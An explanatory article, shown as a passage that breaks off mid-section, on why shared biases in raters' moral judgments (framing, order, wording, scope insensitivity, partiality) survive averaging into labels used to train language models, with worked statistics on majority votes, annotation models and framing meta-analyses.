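# Moral judgment biases that people share, and why averaging over many raters does not remove them

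## What moral labels are, and what makes a judgment biased

A moral label is a recorded human judgment of whether an act is right, wrong or a matter of choice. AI developers use these labels to train language models and to check how well the models' moral judgments match people's. The larger collections contain hundreds of thousands of labels. Most projects ask several people, called raters, to judge each case, then combine their answers into one label using a mean, a majority vote or a statistical model. This step is called aggregation.

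One rater may be tired, careless or eccentric, but averaging many raters' judgments cancels errors that point in different directions. Such errors are called noise, and their effect on the average shrinks as the number of raters grows. But if some feature of a case pushes most raters the same way, the average is also pushed that way, however many raters a developer adds. This is shared bias, though not every rater has to have it. Psychologists have described several tendencies that could produce it in moral judgment, including sensitivity to how a story is told, a weak response to numbers and a preference for one's own side.

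### From a written case to a label

A case can be a single sentence, an anecdote of several paragraphs or an action shown with a picture. The question raters answer about it also varies. In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023), raters saw an action with a picture and judged it morally inappropriate, morally appropriate or physically impossible. Five people judged each case and explained their judgments in their own words, and another worker removed judgments whose explanations made no sense. In the multilingual project behind *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), three raters per scenario chose an action and then rated from 1 to 5 how much each of several ethical principles had mattered to the choice. In other collections, raters compare actions. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes one in which crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online,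 read two actions and marked the less ethical one.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that illustrates how text gets a moral label. For the part on everyday morality, crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test wrote pairs of short first-person stories, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. Other workers then labelled each story, and the team discarded stories on which they disagreed much. Each remaining story received one of two labels, depending on whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. Raters are to assume ordinary circumstances, so the paper treats "I broke into a building" as a clear case of wrongdoing, even though a firefighter might have an excellent reason to do it. For longer stories, the team used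 posts from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong, and kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

A language model reads the story and predicts its label, and training adjusts the model to improve its predictions. Other data consist of pairs in which raters marked one situation, s₁, as more pleasant than another, s₂. For these pairs, the model gives each situation a score U, and training minimises −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. This penalty falls as U(s₁) rises relative to U(s₂). Developers commonly use the same kind of rule to train reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a chatbot's answers. Developers then use those scores to train the chatbot.

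Later projects reuse such labels and create more examples from them. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi, a system that predicts the moral judgments of participants in the United States. Its 1.7 million training examples include the short everyday stories from ETHICS. The team gave each story a verdict in words that fit its original label, chosen from a handwritten list. They also turned statements into questions and varied the punctuation and capital letters. They generated negated copies of rules of thumb from another collection. The negated copy of "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" was "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no, it is kind" as the correct reply. Several examples can therefore come from one rater's verdict and repeat any bias in it, so the 1.7 million examples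 do not represent as many separate judgments.

A model usually receives only a text and a verdict, without the number of raters who agreed, the story each rater had judged just before, or the other ways the text could have been written. Some datasets include more. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), for example, contains 625,000 judgments on 32,000 real-life anecdotes and keeps the spread of verdicts on each anecdote instead of a single label. The spread shows how much people disagreed about the same text, but not how those people would have judged a different text about the same events.

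Researchers combine raters' judgments partly because a model needs a target and three raters may give two different answers. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues also suggested, in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), that a system built on many people's moral views might be morally better than any one of them, for example because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate". That reason applies only to idiosyncratic mistakes, not to those that most raters share. Jiang and colleagues add that a large body of other people's judgments lets researchers rely less on their own values, but they also concede that crowdworkers' "systemic, shared prejudices" can pass into a model trained on those judgments.

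Critics have mostly focused on who the raters are. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to an earlier paper on Delphi, argues that even full demographic records can't make anyone confident that a crowd is morally diverse. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* goes further and argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view, so a designer has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Any of these decisions can introduce shared bias, but measurement has had less attention than the choice of raters. Even a perfectly representative panel would produce a biased label if the question biased everyone on it in the same direction.

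### Six effects

A framing effect occurs when the way someone presents a case changes people's judgment of it, although nothing morally relevant has changed. The best-known form is valence framing, which describes the same outcome in positive or negative terms. A hospital board may support a plan when told that it saves 90 of 100 patients but oppose it when told that it lets 10 of 100 die.

An order effect occurs when the case a person has just judged changes their judgment of the next one. A teacher who has spent the morning dealing with a serious assault may overlook name-calling that she would have punished on a quiet day. A wording effect occurs when the term used in a question changes the judgment. A father might agree that reading a teenager's diary is "wrong" but hesitate when a questionnaire asks whether it should be "forbidden".

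Scope insensitivity means that judgments or donations hardly change when the number of those affected changes greatly. Someone gives twenty euros after a flood leaves 200 people homeless, and would have given about the same if it had left 20,000 homeless. The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to help or care about one specific person more than unnamed or statistical victims. A town may raise money within a week for a sick girl whose photograph hangs in the bakery, while a safer road crossing that would protect several children a year remains unfunded.

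In-group favouritism is judging or treating members of one's own group more favourably than others. For example, a football supporter might call a hard tackle committed when their own team's defender makes it, but thuggish when an opponent does.

### Calling a verdict wrong without an answer key

Calling a rater's answer biased is harder to justify in ethics than in arithmetic. Anyone can check whether seven times eight is 54, but there is no such check for a verdict on lying to a customer.

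When there is no answer key, researchers who study labelling error use substitutes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a measurement that can be wrong because the item is difficult, because the rater has a lasting tendency, or because of something temporary such as fatigue. It uses two standards to identify errors. Under the first, a label is an error if it departs from the consensus. Under the second, a label is an error if the rater who gave it later rejects it. In the data analysed, raters came back after two months to review labels with the written explanations. Their task was not a moral one (they decided whether one sentence follows from another), but both standards can also be applied to moral labels, and both work for slips. Neither is much use against shared bias. When a slanted description sways most raters, the consensus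 is slanted too, and a rater who resisted the slant is counted as mistaken. A rater who reads the same slanted description two months later will probably stand by the first verdict.

A better test of bias compares verdicts on two descriptions of the same case. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where one person stands. More people agree with pulling the lever when the text speaks of saving the five than when it speaks of killing the one, although every reader knows that five will live and one will die. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) explains why this involves a mistake. Anyone who judges an act wrong is committed to judging it wrong in every case that has no morally relevant difference. Replacing "save" with "kill" should not change a person's verdict,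 just as hearing the story in a Scottish accent should not, because neither changes the act. Someone who would approve of pulling the lever after reading one text and condemn it after reading the other is therefore disposed to form beliefs that cannot both be true, and at least one of them is false.

The argument does not show which judgment is false. This is a strength, because the argument relies on no premise about whether one may sacrifice one person for five, so people on either side of that question have to accept it. Perhaps the word "kill" draws attention to something that matters, namely that the bystander causes a death. But causing a death matters equally under the "save" description, so the readers of that text would be the ones who judged wrongly.

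In many experiments each person reads only one version, so the results don't show any single rater contradicting themselves. Demaree-Cotton uses an invented example to show what such results can imply about individuals. Suppose 90% of readers approve of an act under one description and 20% approve under another. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 70 of every 100 people who read the first description would have given the opposite verdict on the second, or more if a few would have shifted the other way. She calls a judgment that would have changed in this way "determined by a frame".

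Demaree-Cotton uses this measure to answer the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. She replies that framing effects show this only if they are strong enough to determine a large share of verdicts, and that his own examples of unreliability involve error rates close to one half. After reviewing the published experiments, she doubts that they show moral intuition in general to be unreliable.

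A combined label can fail at a much lower level than that. Suppose 55 of 100 raters condemn an act under one description and 45 condemn it under another. The two majority labels are opposites, though perhaps only ten people changed their judgment, too few to discredit anyone's moral sense. Adding a thousand raters for each description would only make each majority more secure.

The same argument applies to order and wording effects, with some reservations. A case the rater happened to judge earlier is not part of the later case, so a verdict that depends on it is a contradiction of the same kind. Numerical ratings are weaker evidence here than plain verdicts, because a rater may use the first case to decide what a middling score means, and the number can then change without a change of opinion. Whether a wording effect is a contradiction depends largely on whether the two terms ask the same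 thing. "Wrong" and "forbidden", for example, differ in meaning, since many acts are wrong even though no rule forbids them or should forbid them. When the terms differ in meaning, the raters may be consistent, and the mistake is the developer's for recording both answers under one label.

### Partiality, and the awkward case of numbers

In an experiment that Demaree-Cotton reviews, Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron told people about Nick, who sells Kathy a car and lies to her about a manufacturing defect. Kathy is a stranger in one version, an acquaintance in another, and a friend in a third. Most people thought it worse to deceive the friend, but fewer did when they had read the friend version first. This order effect is an error whatever one believes about friendship. The partiality toward friends may not be an error, since many people, including many moral philosophers, hold that friends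 owe each other more than strangers do.

Hence favouritism and the identifiable-victim effect need a different treatment from framing, order and wording, because calling them errors requires a moral premise. Jiang and colleagues state theirs openly when they test Delphi on whether people of 213 social and demographic identities have the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They assume that everyone has all of these rights and count any denial as bias. Few readers will dispute that premise, but in other cases it is harder to tell bias from justified partiality. The section of ETHICS on justice deals with whether a given reason for treating someone differently is reasonable, on the principle that superficial traits should carry no weight. Its section on duty covers the special obligations that come with roles and prior commitments, where morality requires treating some people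 differently. A mother who feeds her own child first is doing her duty, while an official who serves his cousin first is corrupt. Moral views differ on whether loyalty to a nation or a party is more like the mother's case or the official's.

There is a similar dispute over named victims. Strict impartialists think a name and a photograph add nothing to a person's claim to help. Others think a particular person in front of us, in danger now, has a claim that thousands of people sharing a statistical risk do not. Whichever view is right, a donor who says every life counts the same, and then gives more because she has seen a photograph, fails by her own standard, even though some other standards would allow it.

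Scope insensitivity lies between the two groups. Almost every moral theory agrees that, other things equal, it is worse if 20,000 people lose their homes than if 200 do (a few philosophers deny that numbers count in this way), so a rater who ranks the smaller disaster as worse is wrong on nearly any view. But moral theories disagree about how much worse the larger disaster is and how much more a bystander must give. The donor who gives twenty euros may have a fixed budget for charity, or may believe that her duty is to contribute something and not to match the size of the need. Giving the same answer regardless of how many people are affected is suspicious, but it is clearly a mistake only when the question was how bad the event is.

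For anyone who trains a model on moral labels, the important question about each of the six is whether it shifts a crowd's average judgment or only scatters individual raters around it. Whether a shifted average is a fault depends partly on the purpose. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a system meant to predict human moral judgments would have to reproduce framing effects, whereas a system meant to judge coherently might have to avoid them. Prediction is also harder than it looks, because a crowd's average on the trolley case differs between the two texts, and a dataset that includes only one text gives only that text's average.

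## The arithmetic of averaging: which errors cancel and which stay

Suppose raters judge how wrong an act is on a scale from 1 to 9, and the act deserves a rating of c by whatever moral standard the developer accepts. One rater's answer, x, then has three parts:

x = c + b + e

The shared bias, b, is the difference between c and the average answer of everyone the developer might have asked about this case. The personal deviation, e, is the difference between one rater's answer and that average, so e averages zero across all those people. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how widely raters scatter. (This σ is unrelated to the function of the same name in the training rule for reward models.) Individual raters need not be off by exactly b. For example, if one person in ten overreacts to some word by five points and nobody else reacts to it, b is half a point.

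Now the developer draws n raters independently and takes their mean. Every answer contains the same c and the same b, so adding the answers up and dividing by n leaves both as they were. The personal deviations partly cancel, and the variance of their mean, ē, is σ²/n. The mean therefore misses c by b + ē. Squaring this gives b² + 2bē + ē², and over many repetitions the middle term averages zero because ē does. What remains is

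expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

The number of raters divides only σ². For example, a shared bias of half a point and a standard deviation of 2 points on a 9-point scale would mean that the bias is small and the raters disagree a good deal.

| Raters | Error from bias (b²) | Error from noise (σ²/n) | Bias as share of the total | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 6% | ± 3.9 |
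| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | ± 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 86% | ± 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.0004 | 99.8% | ± 0.04 |

The bias stays the same size as raters are added, but it goes from a negligible part of the error with one rater to almost all of it with ten thousand. A developer who reports the mean with a 95% confidence interval expects the interval to contain the right rating 95 times in 100. In this example it does so about 76 times in 100 with 25 raters, 29 times with 100 raters, and practically never with 1,000. The interval narrows around c + b, the average opinion of the pool, so a reader who takes it for an interval around c will become more confident as it becomes less likely to contain c.

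Disagreement among the raters does not reveal a bias they all share. Under the diversity prediction theorem, which *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) uses to compare groups with their members, the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their answers. Suppose three raters answer 5, 6 and 7 when the right answer is 5. Their squared errors are 0, 1 and 4, which average 1⅔. The mean answer is 6, with a squared error of 1, and the variance of the answers is ⅔. A developer can calculate the variance from the labels alone, but needs the right answer to calculate the other two quantities. The spread of verdicts in Scruples can therefore help estimate σ, the spread of individual errors, but not b, the shared bias.

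It also follows that the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average squared error of its members. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) uses this comparison to define a wise crowd as one whose combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of a member drawn at random. It extends the definition to unequal weights, correlated judges and draws that favour skilled members, and concludes that combining judgments is almost always better than trying to pick the best judge, even when the judges are biased. In the table, averaging ten thousand biased raters reduces the expected squared error from 4.25 to 0.25, but averaging cannot bring it below b².

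Nobody can look up c for a moral case, but c cancels when a researcher compares two descriptions of the same case. The average answer is c + b₁ under one description and c + b₂ under the other, so the difference is b₁ − b₂.

### Raters whose errors move together

The formula above assumes that one rater's deviation carries no information about another's. If deviations are correlated, with an average correlation ρ between any two raters, the variance of the mean contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by n². That comes to (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is the variance that a smaller number of independent raters would have produced:

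effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Even a weak correlation between raters' errors limits how much averaging helps. With ρ = 0.1, the average of 100 raters is about as precise as the average of nine independent ones, and the average of 1,000 is about as precise as that of ten. The limit for a panel of any size is 1/ρ independent raters, here ten, so the last 900 raters add less than one independent rater would.

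Raters' errors can be correlated even if the raters never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a mistake to assume that votes are statistically independent just because voters don't influence one another. Voters share evidence, language and concepts, and sometimes a hot or noisy room, and any of these can push their errors in the same direction. Crowdworkers who label a story at home share at least its text and the wording of the question.

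A shared bias that varies between cases produces correlated errors. Suppose the bias is half a point upwards in half the cases and half a point downwards in the rest. It is still constant within each case, but across all the cases it makes raters' errors vary together. This shared variance is 0.25 out of a total of 4.25, so ρ is about 0.06 and the ceiling is 17 raters. The average of 17 independent, unbiased raters with a variance of 4.25 would have an expected squared error of 4.25/17, or 0.25, which is the b² in the table.

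Researchers can measure ρ directly only if they know which answers are errors, so the clearest figures come from tasks with accepted answers. Several of these figures are for language models that grade text in place of human raters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten such models judged 1,133 pairs of answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206. The ten are therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agree, and the variance of their average vote is about 2.85 times the figure calculated by treating the votes as independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), on product labelling for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was higher between judges built on the same family of models (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34).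 The *SynthAVE* panel still beat each of its members, but in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three datasets.

These numbers should not be applied to people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* suggests that a shortfall this severe is specific to language models, and human raters may well be more varied. On moral questions, ρ is also harder to estimate because two raters who agree may both be right. For example, agreement that murder is wrong is not evidence of a shared error.

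### Majorities that grow surer of the wrong answer

Many moral labels are verdicts, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", and developers combine them by majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 applies to votes between two verdicts, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct verdict, p is above one half, and the voters err independently, then the probability that the majority is correct rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If p is 60%, the majority verdict of 25 voters is right about 85% of the time, and that of 101 voters about 98%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the correct verdict, which nearly always comes up more often in a long series.

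The same reasoning applies to a coin weighted the other way. If p is 40%, one voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 25 about 15%, and a majority vote of 101 about 2%. Here adding raters does harm, which cannot happen with a mean judged by squared error. The harm comes from rounding the vote share to a single verdict. If the correct verdict is scored as 1 and the incorrect one as 0, a single rater has an expected squared error of 0.6. The vote share of a huge crowd settles at 0.4, which reduces the squared error to 0.36. Majority rule then rounds 0.4 down to 0, which raises the squared error to 1.

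Rounding to a majority label can also hide a bias. If 90% of raters condemn an act under one description and 70% under another, the majority label is the same both times, although the share condemning the act has fallen by 20 percentage points. A mean would reflect the whole shift. The majority label changes only if the shift crosses 50%, and then it reverses completely, so the labels most at risk are those in close cases.

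Raters may be right more often than wrong overall but still be misled in particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that allows for this. It treats whatever the voters have in common, such as the evidence, as facts that vary from case to case. Most facts make the correct verdict easier to find, a few are misleading, and once the facts are fixed, voters err independently. If helpful facts are at least as common as equally misleading ones, majorities of larger groups are more reliable, but their reliability approaches a limit below certainty. That limit is the probability that the facts are helpful, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

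Raters of moral cases take their facts from the text of each case. Suppose 60% of the pool would judge correctly on 80% of the cases, only 40% would judge correctly on another 15% because the descriptions are slanted, and the pool would split evenly on the remaining 5%. One rater is right on 56.5% of all the cases, a majority vote of 25 raters is right on about 72.5%, and no number of raters can raise the figure above 82.5%. On the slanted cases, however, accuracy falls from 40% with one rater to 15% with 25, and approaches zero as more are added. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy will see a reason to hire more raters.

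This arithmetic assumes that there is a correct verdict. According to the encyclopedia's entry, it is controversial whether moral judgments can be correct and what their correctness would consist in. The disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, shows a shared bias without that assumption. People chose between a programme certain to save 200 of 600 threatened lives and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. The safe programme was chosen by 72% of people when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but by only 22% when they were described in terms of lives lost.

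If one rater is drawn from each group, the two choose differently about 62% of the time. In 56% of pairs the first picks the safe programme and the second the gamble (0.72 × 0.78), and in 6% they do the reverse (0.28 × 0.22). Two raters who both read about lives saved also differ about 40% of the time, so ordinary disagreement hides much of the effect.

With majority votes of 25 raters, the effect of the wording is no longer hidden. The majority picks the safe programme about 99 times in 100 under the first description, which is about lives saved, and about once in 1,000 under the second. Majorities given different descriptions disagree about 99% of the time, while two majorities that both read about lives saved disagree only about 2% of the time. A developer who checked the labels by repeating the exercise with new raters and the same text would find them almost perfectly reproducible.

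### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Some projects replace the plain majority with a statistical model that gives more weight to better raters. Many of these models build on a method from Dawid and Skene's (1979) *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were working with medical records in which several observers note a patient's condition and nobody knows the true one. The method starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's. It estimates how often and in which direction each observer departs from those labels, uses these error rates to recalculate the labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

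This works well against a bias that only one rater has. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies the method to anaesthetists who rate patients' health. If one of them always rates patients a grade too ill, the model can detect this from the others' ratings and correct for it. The method needs no answer key because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, and *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) accordingly calls it "a popularity contest for labels".

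Inferring accuracy from agreement requires raters' answers to be independent given the true label, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as the key assumption. If it holds, raters seldom make the same mistake except by chance, so the best explanation of their agreement is that they are right. A shared bias breaks the assumption. Raters who share it make the same mistake on the same cases, and a model that assumes independence can only attribute their agreement to the truth.

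In an invented example, five raters label a long series of cases. In 30% of the cases, a slanted word leads three of them to the wrong verdict while the other two resist it, and the majority labels follow the three. Measured against those labels, the swayed raters look about 95% accurate, because they differ from the majority only through occasional slips, and the two who resist look about 70% accurate. In the next round, each swayed rater's vote multiplies the odds of that rater's verdict by 95/5, or 19, while each resister's vote multiplies the odds of the opposite verdict by only 70/30, or about 2.3. On a slanted case, the odds in favour of the wrong label are now 19³ to (70/30)², roughly 1,260 to 1. They would have been 4 to 1 if the model had credited all five raters with 80% accuracy. One swayed rater can now outvote both of the raters who were right.

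*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) lists later models that relax the assumption by allowing for groups of similar workers, correlated workers and biases that depend on the task. These models still need some information besides the raters' agreement, because five raters swayed by the same bias can agree as fully as five who are all correct.

### A betting crowd with an answer key

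Sports predictions can be checked against results. For each American football game, bookmakers publish a point spread, the margin by which they expect the favourite to win. A bet on the favourite pays only if the team wins by more than the spread. Accurate spreads make the two sides of the bet about equally likely to win, and many people have taken that accuracy as proof that betting crowds are wise.

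Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, tested this over a whole football season with fans who wagered more than $20,000. The researchers raised the spreads so that favourites became the worse bet. The crowd still chose the favourite 89% of the time, according to the University of Chicago's summary, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), whereas a crowd whose errors cancelled would have leaned towards the underdogs. When the researchers warned bettors that they had raised the spreads, the figure was still 83%. The lean towards favourites grew over the season. Simmons and colleagues think that bettors explained their wins and losses in ways that rewarded following their intuition.

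One of the researchers describes the probable cause in *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, a post on the research methods blog Data Colada. People first judge which team will win, which is an easier question because it ignores the spread. That is usually the favourite, and people rarely talk themselves out of a first impression. In a contest at his business school, every one of his colleagues predicted significantly more favourites than underdogs.

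In the terms used above, b was large and had the same sign for nearly everyone. More bettors would not have reduced it, and in the ordinary betting market the lean towards favourites may even grow with the number of bettors. Shank, in *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, finds that the share of wagers on the favourite rises as more people bet, although this may be because popular games attract more casual bettors.

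Steyvers and Miller (2014) cite the experiment as evidence that standard averaging cannot remove systematic biases. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found the crowd better than its individual members under every treatment. Both are right. Davis-Stober and colleagues compare the crowd with one of its members, whereas Simmons and colleagues compare it with the outcome of the games, which is the comparison that matters to anyone who wants correct labels. For a simple mean and a member drawn with equal chances, the first comparison could hardly have favoured the member, given the identity described above.

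In another condition of the experiment, fans estimated by how many points one team would beat the other, instead of choosing a side against the spread, and their predictions were unbiased. The games and the kind of fans were the same, and only the question differed. So b depends on the question as well as the crowd, and a crowd that is unbiased on one question may be biased on another.

### When a bias survives averaging

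A tendency that psychologists find in individuals biases the combined label only if it has a net direction across raters. Suppose a vivid detail makes half the raters one point harsher and the other half one point more lenient. Every rater is affected, yet b is zero. The detail adds 1 to the variance of the answers, which averaging reduces like any other noise. In the example where a tenth of raters overreact, b is half a point even though the other raters are unaffected. The number of people who show an effect is therefore a poor guide to the error that remains after averaging, which depends on the average signed shift.

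For a bias to survive averaging, the cue that triggers it must also be the same in every label. The temporary influences that Chew and colleagues describe cancel if they vary from one rater to the next. If each rater gets the cases in a different random order, one may judge a lie straight after a murder and another after a parking offence, so the effect of the preceding case becomes noise. If everyone gets the same order, that effect becomes part of b. The wording of a case is usually the same for every rater, because a dataset usually contains one text per case. If half the people in the disease problem's pool had read each version, about 47% of them would have chosen the safe programme. That figure is no more correct than 72% or 22%, but it would not have depended on one wording alone.

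Finally, the bias remains after averaging only if the pool is unbalanced on the trait behind it. If supporters of the tackler's club rate a hard tackle one point more leniently than it deserves and supporters of the other club rate it one point more harshly, b is zero in an even mixture of the two. With 80% from one club and 20% from the other, b is 0.6 points in the direction of the larger group's bias, and it stays at 0.6 with ten times as many raters from the same stadium. This is why Davis-Stober and colleagues find that the best judge to add to a crowd may be a less skilled one who errs in the opposite direction. When a bias pushes everyone the same way, every pool is unbalanced because no one has the opposite bias.

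## Experiments that change only the wording or the order of a moral case

To measure how differently two descriptions of a case bias people's judgments, a researcher randomly assigns people to two groups, gives each group one version and compares the groups' average judgments. Because the assignment is random, a gap larger than noise comes from the versions themselves. Psychologists call this a between-subjects design, as opposed to a within-subjects design, in which the same people judge every version. A between-subjects experiment measures how far the average judgment moves, and developers store the average judgment as a label.

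### The disease problem

For the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave questionnaires in class to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. All the students read that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and that it could adopt one of two programmes. Different groups of students read different descriptions of the programmes.

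| Description | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people are saved: chosen by 72% | One chance in three that all 600 are saved, two in three that none are: 28% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | 400 people die: chosen by 22% | One chance in three that nobody dies, two in three that all 600 do: 78% |

The outcomes are the same in both rows. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

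They explain it with prospect theory, their theory of how people choose under risk. It holds that people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Wording about saving people suggests a reference point at which all 600 die, while wording about deaths suggests one at which nobody does. The square root of the number of lives can illustrate the diminishing value. As gains, 200 lives are then worth about 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the certain programme is better. As losses, 400 certain deaths count for 20, while a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths counts for 16.3, so the gamble is better. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which pushes choices in the same direction. The text sets the reference point and every reader in a group gets the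 same text, so the theory predicts that most of them will prefer the same programme.

The students said which programme they favoured, but a person can favour a programme without thinking it morally better, so Demaree-Cotton left the disease problem out of her review. Parkinson and Byrne (2017), in *Moral judgments of risky choices*, asked 207 people online to rate how morally acceptable each programme was on a scale from 1 to 5. People who read about deaths rated the gamble as more acceptable than the certain programme. People who read about lives saved rated the certain programme higher than people who read about deaths did.

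The participants then learned that a man called John had chosen one of the programmes, and judged him for a good or a bad outcome. They gave him most credit for a good outcome if he had made the choice that is typical under the description they had read, and more blame for a bad outcome if he had made the other choice. A second experiment with 173 people gave the same pattern. The description therefore also affects verdicts on other people's conduct, which are closer to what most moral datasets contain.

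### How large the effect is across experiments

The effect is usually smaller than in the original experiment. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants in all. Each experiment described a moral case once by its good side and once by its bad side, with the same expected outcome both times. The paper measured the effect as d, the difference between two group means in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The average d for between-subjects experiments was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57), compared with about 1.2 for the original result of 72% against 22%.

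McDonald and colleagues gave a result a positive sign if it went in the direction that Tversky and Kahneman had found, and a negative sign if it went the other way. For trolley cases, they treated sacrificing one person to save more as the counterpart of the certain programme. Shifts in opposite directions would therefore have cancelled in their average, as they would in a label that combines many raters' judgments. The average was 0.50, so the shifts did not cancel.

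The average did not depend much on who took part or whether they did so online. It was 0.52 for students and 0.46 for other people, and about 0.50 both online and in person. Neither difference was statistically significant. This matters for moral datasets because many of their raters are crowdworkers, who work online and need not be students. However, the online average comes from only 31 results, compared with 202 from laboratories and classrooms.

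Most of the evidence comes from the disease problem. Of the 243 results that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the unchanged problem, 91 from variants with changes such as a different disaster or number of lives, and 36 from all other moral scenarios. The unchanged problem had an average effect of 0.55, against 0.46 for all the other scenarios. Scenarios with no risk to human life supplied only 25 results, with an average effect of 0.43. In one experiment outside the disease problem, *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma*, 591 undergraduates received a positive, neutral or negative description of a trolley case, and the description had a significant effect. There is far less evidence about lying, theft or loyalty, which make up much of an everyday moral dataset.

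The results also vary more between experiments than chance would explain. About 80% of the variation reflected real differences between studies (the I² statistic), and McDonald and colleagues estimated the variance of the underlying effects at 0.10. If those effects follow a bell curve around 0.50, about 95% of them lie between −0.1 and 1.1, so a new pair of descriptions might have no effect or a very large one.

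### Correcting for studies that nobody published

Journals publish statistically significant results more readily than others. A small study reaches significance only if its effect happens to be large, so small studies with weak effects tend to stay unpublished, and the average published effect is too high. McDonald and colleagues looked for this bias by plotting each study's effect size against its standard error, which is larger for smaller studies. Without selective publication, the points should form a symmetrical funnel, with large studies close to the average and small ones scattered evenly on both sides. Their plot has few small studies with weak effects and a large cluster along the line where results just become significant.

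They then used a method called trim-and-fill, which works on the shape of the funnel:

1. It removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side until the remaining points are symmetrical, and takes their centre as a new estimate of the average.
2. It puts the removed studies back and adds an invented mirror image of each one on the sparse side.
3. It averages the real and invented studies together.

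Here the method added 93 invented studies, more than a quarter of the enlarged set, and the average fell from 0.50 to 0.22. The new confidence interval, from 0.16 to 0.28, understates the uncertainty because the calculation treats the invented results as observed data.

The correction also assumes that selective publication made the funnel lopsided, but small studies may have found larger effects for other reasons. If they more often used the unchanged disease problem, for example, trim-and-fill would remove part of a real effect. The cluster at the significance line suggests that the correction may instead remove too little. McDonald and colleagues suspect that some researchers, knowingly or not, adjusted their analyses until the results became significant. In that case the published figures are too high, and adding mirror images of them does not correct them. McDonald and colleagues conclude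 that the effect is roughly a quarter to a half of a standard deviation, but a large experiment registered in advance would be better evidence than either figure.

Even the lower figure matters for a close case. Suppose raters' attitudes to an act follow a bell curve and each rater condemns the act when their attitude passes some threshold. If opinion is evenly divided, an effect of 0.22 means about 54% condemn the act under one description and 46% under the other. The majority of 101 raters would then judge the act in the direction the wording favors about 81% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 raters would do so more than 99% of the time. With an effect of 0.50, the split would be 60 to 40.

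### A case judged after a worse one

In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the people on the track is to push a heavy man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Far fewer people accept this than accept pulling a lever to send the trolley onto a side track, as in the switch case. Several researchers have asked whether people's judgments depend on which case they judge first.

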